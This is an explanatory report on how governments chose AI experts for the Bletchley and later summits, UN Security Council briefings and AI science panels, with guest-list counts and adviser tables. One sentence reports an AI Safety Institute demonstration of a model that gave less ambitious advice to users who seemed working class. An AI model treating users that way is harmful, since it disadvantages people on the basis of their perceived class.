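# How governments chose AI experts for international summits and UN bodies, 2023–2026

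## The meetings, the ways experts are chosen, and the scientists who appear most often

Since 2023 governments have discussed artificial intelligence at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England and at three meetings of the UN Security Council. They have also set up two expert bodies to report on the science. Officials cannot do this work alone. At the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), its first on AI, Secretary-General António Guterres told members that "there is a huge skills gap around AI in Governments". So each time someone has had to choose which scientists would speak, write or advise. The choice is not neutral, because leading AI scientists disagree sharply about how dangerous the technology is.

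The host is the government that organises a meeting and controls its programme and invitations. In the Security Council, the president plays much the same role, and the presidency passes to a different member each month.

| Date | Meeting or body | Host or appointing authority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council briefing on AI | United Kingdom, as Council president |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom |
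| From November 2023 | International AI Safety Report | United Kingdom for the chair; governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD for the advisers |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom |
| 19 December 2024 | Security Council briefing on AI | United States, as Council president |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council open debate on AI | South Korea, as Council president |
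| February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN scientific panel) | UN General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India |
| June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian | France |

The hosts had different goals. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes a gradual move from testing and safety at Bletchley to investment, skills and access to computing power in New Delhi. Hosts with different goals may well want different guests, though they may also invite the same famous people to discuss different topics.

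### What each role can influence

The chair of a report probably has the most influence, because the chair helps decide what governments later treat as established and what they treat as open. After Bletchley, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The countries at the summit had agreed to support the work, according to *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement by Mila, the research institute he founded.

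A panel member has the same kind of influence but shares it with more colleagues. The UN scientific panel has 40 members, who produce an annual report and may add shorter briefs on subjects they choose. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it covers only non-military AI and cannot make rules or prescribe policy, but the UN does not review or approve its findings. Members serve in a personal capacity, without instructions from a government or employer. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that when the Assembly appointed the members, Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and a group of other states, called on them to uphold the panel's independence.

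Briefers address the Security Council for a few minutes before its members speak. They have no vote and take no part in drafting anything the Council later adopts, but they can put an idea on the official record in front of fifteen governments. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, used his briefing in July 2023 to suggest that the Council set up a working group on AI, but only the members could act on it.

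Keynote speakers at a summit talk mostly to the press and the public. They can set a tone and help the host signal what the event is about. Invited participants get less attention but perhaps better access. The UK streamed the Bletchley keynotes online but limited the discussions to around 100 people, few enough for an academic to argue with a minister directly. Few of these exchanges are recorded, so their influence is the hardest to judge from outside.

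A scientist can also attend as part of a delegation, the group a government sends to represent it. This role differs from all those above because a delegate speaks for the government rather than the science.

### Four routes to a seat

The simplest method is for the host to invite the experts. The UK government did this for Bletchley, and nobody outside it had a formal say in the guest list. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance said the list would be short and would consist of governments, firms, researchers and campaign groups that had "already done thinking in this area". Two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened the discussions with other countries and the leading AI companies. Clifford later said publicly that the places would be divided roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety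 Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023).

The host has a little less freedom in the Security Council. Rule 39 of its procedure lets the Council invite "persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose" to supply information. The president proposes the names, but the invitation is legally a decision of the whole Council. *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) explains that if a member objects, the Council votes on the invitation, which needs nine votes out of fifteen. The permanent members have no veto because the matter is procedural. In October 2020 Russia, then president, proposed José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, for a meeting on Syria. Three members voted for him, six voted against and six abstained, so the invitation failed. The Russian ambassador read out Bustani's remarks as part of his own statement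 instead. Sievers and Daws count only two earlier cases in which a vote blocked an invitation under rule 39. A president can therefore usually expect to get the briefers it wants, unless seven members withhold their votes.

A second route is nomination, in which a government proposes a named person for a seat on an expert body. Governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair of the International AI Safety Report. Each government or organisation makes its own choice, and the chair has to work with the people they nominate.

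An open call is a public invitation to apply, with published criteria. The call for the UN scientific panel ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat. The UN assessed candidates first on expertise. It then looked for a spread of disciplines, regions and levels of development, and a balance of women and men, with no more than two members of any one nationality. In the political step that followed, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people and the General Assembly appointed them. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The selection also gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states, so an applicant could come through the open call and have a government's backing too.

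The last route is election by fellow members. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the 40 panel members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Governments did not vote, but they had approved all 40 members about three weeks earlier.

### Five scientists and their stated views

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the best-known signatories and noted that Meta's leaders were not among them. The statement came seven weeks before the Security Council first took up AI, and much of what follows uses it to show where people stood at the time.

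**Yoshua Bengio** (Canada) is a professor at the Université de Montréal, the founder of Mila and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. He signed the statement. In his essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on 22 May 2023, he had already argued that systems beyond human control did not yet exist but could arise by accident or malice, and that nobody knew how to make a superintelligent machine reliably safe.

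**Yann LeCun** (France and the United States) was Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University when he testified before a US Senate committee in 2023 (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He held both posts when he briefed the Security Council in December 2024. His view in June 2023 was sharply different from Bengio's. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), published on 15 June, reported that he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". He was speaking to the BBC at a Meta event in Paris, according to Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

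**Fei-Fei Li** (United States) is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and co-directed its Institute for Human-Centered AI when she briefed the Council in December 2024. Li (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, thanked Secretary of State Antony Blinken for inviting her and spoke of scientific possibility and urgent global responsibility. The text dates from the day of the meeting and records what she told the Council, but it is poor evidence of why the US government invited her.

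**Stuart Russell** (United States, born in Britain) is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He signed the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. He was also one of more than 1,000 experts who signed an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which he defended in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*.

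**Yi Zeng** (China) is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and sat on a national committee on AI governance in 2023. TechNode (2023) named him as one of three Chinese experts who had signed the statement. He explained his reasons a few days later in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023). He wrote that AI could threaten human survival in the long run, but that existing systems, which understand neither people nor death, were the more pressing worry. He wanted a global AI safety committee open to all countries.

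### Why a name does not reveal a motive

When the UK invited Zeng in July 2023, it might have wanted a well-known specialist in AI governance, a Chinese voice at the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, or someone who took extinction seriously a few months before its own safety summit. Zeng would have been a sensible choice in each case. The UK might also have invited Zeng because someone else was unavailable.

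Most of the other invitations are also hard to interpret. The United States picked LeCun and Li, who were both very eminent and both worked at American institutions. This could be ordinary deference to fame, but it could equally be the promotion of national champions, meaning scientists, executives or companies that a government advances because their success counts as the country's own. Britain's appointment of Bengio is slightly easier to interpret because he is Canadian, which rules out the simplest explanation based on nationality. But it is still hard to separate his fame from the summit's agenda as reasons for choosing him, since he was one of the two most cited computer scientists in the world and was publicly worried about the risks the summit was about.

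Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but they disagree about existential risk. This helps separate the effect of an expert's prestige from the effect of their opinions. A host who cared only about prestige should have been roughly indifferent between the two. If hosts with one agenda kept choosing Bengio and hosts with another kept choosing LeCun, prestige alone would be a poor explanation.

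That comparison depends on a match between the views an expert had stated publicly before being chosen and what the chooser wanted the meeting to stress. The views must have been stated beforehand because guests adapt their remarks to the occasion. The number of people who held the view also matters. TechNode reported that more than 370 people had signed the extinction statement, so even a government that wanted a signatory would have needed another reason to choose a particular one.

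Stated criteria are the most direct evidence of why experts were chosen, but they tend to be loose. In September 2024 a member of the public asked the British government how it was choosing researchers for a conference on AI companies' safety frameworks, and complained that many people fitted the description already given. The government replied in *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) that it looked for a record of high-quality relevant work and preferred hands-on technical experience, within a limit of 90 places. These criteria narrow the field but don't explain why one qualified person was chosen over another.

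Drafts of a rule can reveal more about governments' motives than the final text. The UN panel's rule gives "due consideration" to national nominations, which is weaker than a right to appoint members but stronger than not mentioning nominations at all. If earlier drafts gave governments more or less influence, the changes show what some governments cared about enough to bargain over.

The Security Council offers something closer to an experiment, because the forum and the rule for invitations stayed the same under three different presidents. Each president also wrote a concept note, a short paper on the meeting's purpose, which can be compared with the list of people invited. Britain sent its note with the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), four days before the briefing, and South Korea sent its note with the UN Security Council's *Letter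 dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025), five days before. The comparison is limited by the small number of cases and by the 26 months between the first and last meetings, during which both the technology and the politics changed a good deal.

The best evidence would be the names of people whom a host considered and rejected, but these rarely become public. A contested vote under rule 39 puts a rejected briefer on the public record, but summit hosts hold no such votes. For Bletchley, the UK government published a list of organisations and governments without any personal names. When asked for the names in January 2024, it replied that a fuller list would follow and that it was checking compliance with data-protection law, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2024) record. Meta was on the published list, but Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* reported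 beforehand that LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was "not thought to be attending". If he was absent, Britain may not have invited him, he may have declined, or Meta may have preferred to send someone else.

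## Bletchley Park, November 2023: a British guest list of about one hundred

LeCun attended the Bletchley summit. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was there on the first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. By his account, Meta argued the optimists' case in force, with LeCun as its scientist and Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, as its political voice. The guests at a summit on dangerous AI therefore included the best-known opponent of the extinction warnings.

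### Who chose, and by what rule

Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black ran the preparations for the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Clifford, an investor, took about twelve weeks away from Entrepreneur First, the start-up programme he co-founded. Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Six days after the summit, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Mian speaks of "our judgments" about whom to invite, so the department evidently helped draw up the list too. It is unclear how the department and the two organisers divided the decisions.

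In early October, Clifford announced on X the rough split of guests between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, and Tech Monitor quoted him. Companies would qualify if they were "building the most powerful models". UKTN reported that the venue was small and that he wanted a focused discussion.

The published test for academics and campaigners was looser, requiring that they had "already done thinking in this area". The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, released on 25 September, defined the area narrowly, focusing the summit on misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government thought existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and job losses.

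A test like this favours insiders. Mian told MPs that some of the technical expertise was in quite a small set of organisations, several of them small. The test also favours people who take the risk seriously, because someone who finds loss of control far-fetched will rarely have spent years studying it. A trade union with long experience of software that manages workers had thought a lot about AI, but not in this area.

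In practice the organisers applied the test broadly. The programme the UK government published on 16 October devoted one of the eight first-day discussions to bias, election disruption and inequality, and some of the guests had become known for their work on those subjects.

### Counting the published list

The UK government published its list of confirmed attendees on 31 October, the day before the summit. Excluding Britain, it has 120 entries: 46 under academia and civil society, 40 companies and industry bodies, 27 governments and seven multilateral organisations. Academia and civil society got 38% of the entries, compared with about half the places under Clifford's split, and industry got a third instead of a quarter.

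The number of entries on the guest list is only a rough guide to how many people attended. Martin put the attendance at just over one hundred. Helen Margetts works at both the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, so she could have represented two entries. Margetts (2023), in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, recalled roundtables of 35 delegates each, which would make 140 people if four ran at the same time.

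Of the 46 academic and civil society entries, 38 had their headquarters in three countries: 22 in the United States, 13 in Britain and three in Canada. Real ML is the American entry whose location is least certain. China had two entries, and Argentina, Ireland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had one each. The remaining entry, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, is an African Union body and has no single country.

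Sorting the entries by main concern takes more judgement. The count below is based on what each organisation mainly worked on in 2023, regardless of who represented it. The doubtful cases are organisations with a broader remit that lean towards one concern because of a known project or a prominent staff member.

| Main concern | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 7: Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy | 5: Chinese Academy of Sciences, Mila, RAND, Université de Montréal, University of California, Berkeley |
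| Present harms | 6: Ada Lovelace Institute, African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation | 4: Collective Intelligence Project, Oxford Internet Institute, Real ML, Responsible AI UK |
| General research or policy | 24: the remaining universities, academies, think tanks and funders | |

Four of the five doubtful cases in the first row are there because Bengio, Russell and Zeng had signed the extinction statement. Bengio accounts for two of the four, since he worked at both Mila and the Université de Montréal. The fifth is Open Philanthropy, which funds many causes but counts under catastrophic risk because of its AI grants.

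On these figures the two camps were nearly level, at seven against six, or twelve against ten with the doubtful cases. Apollo Research and Conjecture, which both work on the dangers of advanced systems, are listed among the companies, and counting them would widen the gap slightly. But the two fields differed in size. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter just before the summit asking for more attention to present harms. Far fewer groups worked mainly on catastrophic risk from AI, so a much larger share of them probably got in.

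### The Taskforce's advisers and partners

Several of the catastrophic-risk groups were already working with the British government. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, took charge of a new team inside the department, set up to give the state its own means of testing advanced models. On 7 September the team became known as the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) and named the first seven members of its advisory board. Three came from national security, including the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and one was a doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Clifford was vice-chair. The two AI researchers were Bengio and Paul Christiano, a co-founder of the Alignment Research Center who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Both were worried about advanced AI, and the board had no AI researcher who shared LeCun's views.

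The Taskforce also announced that it would work with six outside organisations:

- ARC Evals, the part of the Alignment Research Center that tested models for catastrophic risks
- Redwood Research
- RAND
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm
- the Collective Intelligence Project, which would develop tests of social effects
- the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement

All of them except Redwood were on the guest list eight weeks later, if ARC Evals counts under its parent.

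Mian told MPs that the advisory board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio", whom Britain then commissioned to chair the State of the Science report. He also said that both the Taskforce's appointments and the summit's invitations were meant to draw in a wide range of expertise. Neither remark shows that the Taskforce proposed guests, and a government that searched twice in a small field would find many of the same people anyway. But Clifford writes on his website that he led the design of the Taskforce before he led the preparations for the summit, so the two searches had a person in common.

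The government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in early September, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had been the board's interim chair, signed the letter criticising the summit. So did Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of another advisory body, the AI Council. When MPs asked why the board had gone, Mian said that the members' terms had ended. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, replied that governments normally replace people whose terms end. The timing suggests that Britain changed its advisers as its priorities changed, although no official said so.

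### Who led the discussions, and whether critics were there

Politicians or officials chaired four of the eight roundtables on the first day. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, led the session on misuse, and Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, led the one on loss of control. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, led the session on what companies should do, and its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, led the one on what scientists should do.

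Yi Zeng chaired the discussion of unpredictable leaps in capability. Marietje Schaake of Stanford led the one on harm to society, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI led the one on national policy, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the one on international cooperation. Zeng was the only AI researcher among the eight chairs. Neither Bengio nor Russell chaired a session. According to the UK government, British ministers chaired all three ministerial roundtables on the second day.

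According to summaries the UK government published after the first day, Teo's group agreed that current models posed no existential risk but found too little evidence to rule out such a risk from future models. It also raised the possibility of pausing some kinds of development. Schaake's group used the phrase "existential threat" to describe the effect of AI on democracy, human rights and equality.

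Three guests describe real disagreement at the summit. Martin thought "doomer-ism" dominated some discussions but by no means all, and he placed himself nearer to the optimists. Margetts had expected little from a summit with such a narrow focus but found the day important, though she disliked hearing speakers repeat that science fiction had become science fact. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, reported that some delegates wanted more attention to bias, disinformation and jobs. All three had reason to think well of a guest list that included them, but they agree that there was disagreement, even though they differ on much else.

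LeCun's presence is weak evidence of what Britain wanted, because Meta qualified as a builder of powerful models and may have decided for itself whom to send. The invitation to Mistral, a young French company, is stronger evidence. Clifford told MPs that the second day had a separate invitation list with nine AI developers on it. Seven were the companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that summer, and the organisers added Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral. He said that Mistral's focus on open-source models made it "an important voice to have at the table". Whether developers should release powerful models openly was one of the most contested safety questions at the summit, so the host deliberately invited a company from the other side of that debate.

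Carnegie was one of the few civil society groups admitted to the closed session with Sunak that day. By Cuéllar's account, its staff had already advised the UK behind the scenes, arguing for an international expert panel and for testing models before release.

### British institutions and companies

Britain gave its own institutions many places at the summit but few prominent roles. The two British chairs on the first day, Donelan and McLean, both held government posts. The 13 British entries under academia and civil society include the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Alan Turing Institute, which each hosted an official event before the summit. They also include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Clifford chaired, and the Blavatnik School, where Black was a fellow. Those ties could explain the invitations, or could only reflect how small the British policy world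 is.

The companies followed a similar pattern. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry entries had American headquarters. Eight were British: Apollo Research, ARM, Conjecture, Darktrace, Faculty AI, Graphcore, Stability AI and the trade body techUK. The eight exclude Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. Graphcore designs chips and Darktrace sells cybersecurity, so Clifford's rule about the most powerful models would have kept both out. The organisers also relaxed the rule for foreign companies, including the American data company Palantir and the German defence company Helsing.

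They kept much closer to it on the second day, when no British-owned developer was among the nine. Stability AI, which competed with OpenAI in image generation, was not included. Sunak said he wanted to make Britain the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, and inviting famous foreigners probably served that aim better than inviting British scientists.

### The invitation to China

China was the most disputed guest. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September, shortly after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, an allegation he denied. Cleverly said Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks while excluding "one of the leading nations in AI tech", HuffPost UK reported. Clifford said in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that an international conversation about governing AI would not have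 been credible without at least inviting China.

Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, asked him to reconsider inviting China. She wrote that no reasonable person expected China to keep any agreement made at such a summit, according to City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. Sunak kept the invitation open, and his deputy, Oliver Dowden, confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

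Clifford and some colleagues had gone to Beijing to prepare. He told ChinaTalk that they tried to invite a range of Chinese voices from government, companies and universities, "within the range of limitations". He also said that China was very keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend. The Chinese government may therefore have influenced which of them came, and could presumably have stopped any of them from attending.

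Besides the government delegation under Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, the list has four Chinese organisations: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. Zeng, from the Academy, is the only Chinese scientist named in the British summaries. Britain had given him a prominent role twice in four months, at the Security Council and then at Bletchley. His signature on the extinction statement fits the summit's theme, but Britain may also have chosen him because it had little time and already knew him.

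Britain may not have found it hard to find Chinese guests who shared its concerns. At the Beijing Academy of AI, Clifford heard a presentation on systems that copy themselves and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He was struck that the speakers sorted the risks much as Western safety forums did. The official Chinese message at the summit was broader. Wu called for countries to share AI on open-source terms, the South China Morning Post reported, and Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* stressed the delegation's demand that developing countries be better represented.

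China did not attend Sunak's session on the second day. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always planned the session for "like-minded" countries, because it dealt with security testing and because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. Chinese officials joined the ministers' meeting held at the same time.

### The objections and the replies

Some critics complained about secrecy. In mid-October the department refused to tell a campaign group who was coming, and called its silence "entirely normal" for a summit of this kind, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit*. The list of organisations came out on the eve of the meeting. In November a parliamentary question asked for the invitation and attendance lists, which together would have shown who declined. The UK government replied that it had consulted widely, and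 referred to the organisations it had already named.

Investors complained on behalf of start-ups. Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean told Tech Monitor that ministers might take decisions without hearing from companies on the front line. Clifford had already written that start-ups had no more vocal champion than him, but that the summit was about frontier risk. He denied helping the largest companies to "pull up the drawbridge", arguing that those with potentially dangerous systems should face more scrutiny and everyone else should be free to innovate. The final list also weakened the complaint somewhat, since UKTN classed 16 of the 34 technology companies as start-ups or scale-ups, although most of the 16 were among the older and larger ones.

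The most widely shared objection was to the summit's subject. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in September that he was concerned about the narrowing to frontier AI, though his institute still got a place. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) contains its main passages. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event, too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention to people who lose a job because of an algorithm or a loan because of their postcode. At least two of the signatories, AI Now and Mozilla, were on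 the guest list the government released the next day.

Sunak had defended the focus four days earlier, saying that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over at present but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it came about. After the summit, Mian told MPs that some of the reporting beforehand had set civil society groups worried about today's harms against technical organisations worried about existential risk. He called this division "massively oversold" and said the groups on the list did not all belong to one camp, which the count above supports. Clifford added that the AI Safety Institute, the Taskforce's successor, had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

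These replies do not address the unions' complaint. The TUC, the American federation AFL-CIO and the International Trade Union Confederation had all signed the letter, and the guest list includes no unions. When an MP asked about organisations that felt left out, Mian mentioned civil society groups and companies but not unions. Some guests shared the concern. After the first day's roundtables, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that she wanted trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

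## The International AI Safety Report: a chair picked by Britain, advisers named by governments

Britain also used the Bletchley summit to launch a scientific report, which outlasted Sunak's government and reached its second full edition in February 2026. Britain chose the chair, who chose the writers. Each participating government named one adviser to comment on the drafts.

### How Britain chose the chair

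The founding document is the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement from the summit's second day. In the statement, Britain alone, "as host", commissions Bengio to chair the report, which all the countries at Bletchley had agreed to support. The statement mentions his Turing Award and his membership of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, but gives no selection criteria, names no other candidates and does not refer to his views on risk.

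Whatever its motive, Britain had good reason to stress neutral credentials, because it needed governments as different as China's and America's to accept him. Officials also already knew him from the Taskforce's advisory board, which may have mattered as much as his fame or public warnings.

The same statement gave the report a "narrowly defined scope" before Bengio or any adviser had started work. The report was to summarise the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI models, make no policy recommendations and come out before the next summit. Britain would also supply the secretariat.

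An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 for Paris, and the second in February 2026 for New Delhi. Bengio chaired all three. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, Britain agreed with the participating countries to keep the secretariat until they found it a suitable long-term home, and Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025.

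### What the advisers can do to the text

The rules date from 1 February 2024, when Britain also announced the first advisers. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final decision on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. He appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, mostly well-known academics, to guide them. The rules do not explain how to choose or replace a chair.

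The governments' nominees sit on the Expert Advisory Panel, which Bengio chairs. The panel must meet at least twice during the preparation of each report to comment on drafts. Its members cannot vote on the text or veto publication. If they disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if that fails the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version. Members who still object can have their objections printed in a footnote or an appendix, which is the only power they have that does not depend on persuading Bengio.

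One adviser, the Irish nominee Ciarán Seoighe, objected in an appendix to the interim report (Bengio 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*) that its tone was excessively negative. He feared that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would take the report less seriously as a result. He also asked for more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. The two later editions list no such appendix in their contents. The advisers may have been more satisfied with them, or may have preferred to complain in private.

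The secretariat has a less visible influence. It leads the work of forming the panel, collects the advisers' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also manages the recruitment of writers and advises Bengio on whom to pick. Most of its staff work for the British government's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the rest come from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The British institute supplied eight people for the January 2025 edition and nine for the 2026 edition, while Mila supplied two and then five.

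The rules support the claim that no government could dictate the text, and Bengio wrote in his foreword to the interim report that Britain's agreement to the scientists' complete independence mattered to him. The British government's broader claim, that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content, is too strong if taken literally. Officials from many countries commented on the drafts, and in the same foreword Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope".

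### The panel in July 2025

The panel began with 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had joined by January 2025, bringing the number of seats to 33. The countries are those Britain invited to Bletchley, including New Zealand, which the British statement of November 2023 did not list among the countries represented there.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, updated on 4 July 2025, lists each nominee's name and job. The table sorts them by their main post at the time.

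| Kind of nominee | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officials | Canada, EU, France, Israel, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, OECD, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, UN, United States | Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Ukraine | 20 |
| Academics | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea | | 5 |
| Heads of research institutes | Germany, Spain | Indonesia, Rwanda | 4 |
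| Company executives | Japan, Mexico | | 2 |
| Vacant | Australia, Philippines | | 2 |

The nominees whose status as officials is doubtful all worked for or advised the state without holding an ordinary government post. Seoighe was deputy head of Ireland's research funding agency. Italy's Andrea Monti was a legal expert for a government undersecretary, though the interim report had listed him under a university. The Dutch nominee was a researcher at a council that advises the government, and the Ukrainian nominee chaired an expert committee on AI development. The Indonesian and Rwandan nominees are doubtful cases because they ran bodies that seem to do as much coordination and policy work as research.

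The South Korean entry mistakenly describes Kyoung Mu Lee as technical adviser to the "Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", which is the job of the Nigerian nominee, Olubunmi Ajala. The interim report and the first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, both list Lee in the department of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University, so he counts as an academic.

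Officials held about two-thirds of the filled seats, or just over half excluding the doubtful cases. That is a high share for a panel of experts, although some of the officials are scientists. Canada, New Zealand and Britain each named a chief science adviser. Under the notice, members are also expected to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, which an official is usually better placed to do than a professor.

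### Sony, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a French ministry

Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer and the panel's most obvious candidate for a national champion. His presence is in tension with Bengio's decision to exclude private-sector input from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Kitano was on the panel throughout, as were Dominic Ligot of the Philippine firm CirroLytix and Mexico's José Ramón López Portillo, then at the company Q Element. Bengio may have regarded Kitano as speaking for Japan rather than for Sony, or he may have had no power to refuse him, since the rules leave nominations to governments.

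China named Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Britain had picked twice before. Most governments sent officials, but China chose a researcher who had signed the extinction statement. His prominence at these meetings therefore does not reflect Britain's preferences alone. His selection is weaker evidence that the Chinese government shared his worries, because a government that wanted its comments heard would also have had reason to send someone the chair and secretariat already took seriously.

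France chose Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI, who worked in the government's directorate for business. He had the most direct role in national policy of the three men, and he represented a government preparing to host its own summit. France did not send a Mistral executive or one of the country's well-known AI scientists.

Each government picked one of its own nationals, as was more or less expected under the rules, so these choices are little evidence of whether governments promote their own nationals when they are free to choose anyone. The type of person they picked is more informative. In July 2025, only Japan and Mexico had a company executive as their adviser.

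### Who left the panel and who replaced them

When Britain announced the panel in February 2024, the American nominee was Saif Khan. *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* (Landi, 2024) lists him as senior adviser on critical and emerging technologies to the commerce secretary. By July 2025, Abby Warren, the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, had replaced him. The table shows every seat whose holder changed between the interim report and the 2026 edition.

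| Seat | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Bronwyn Fox | Vacant | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Jonathan Collas |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Aoife McLysaght |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema (interim) | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| OECD | No seat | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
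| Philippines | Dominic Ligot | Dominic Ligot | Vacant | Leandro Angelo Aguirre |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
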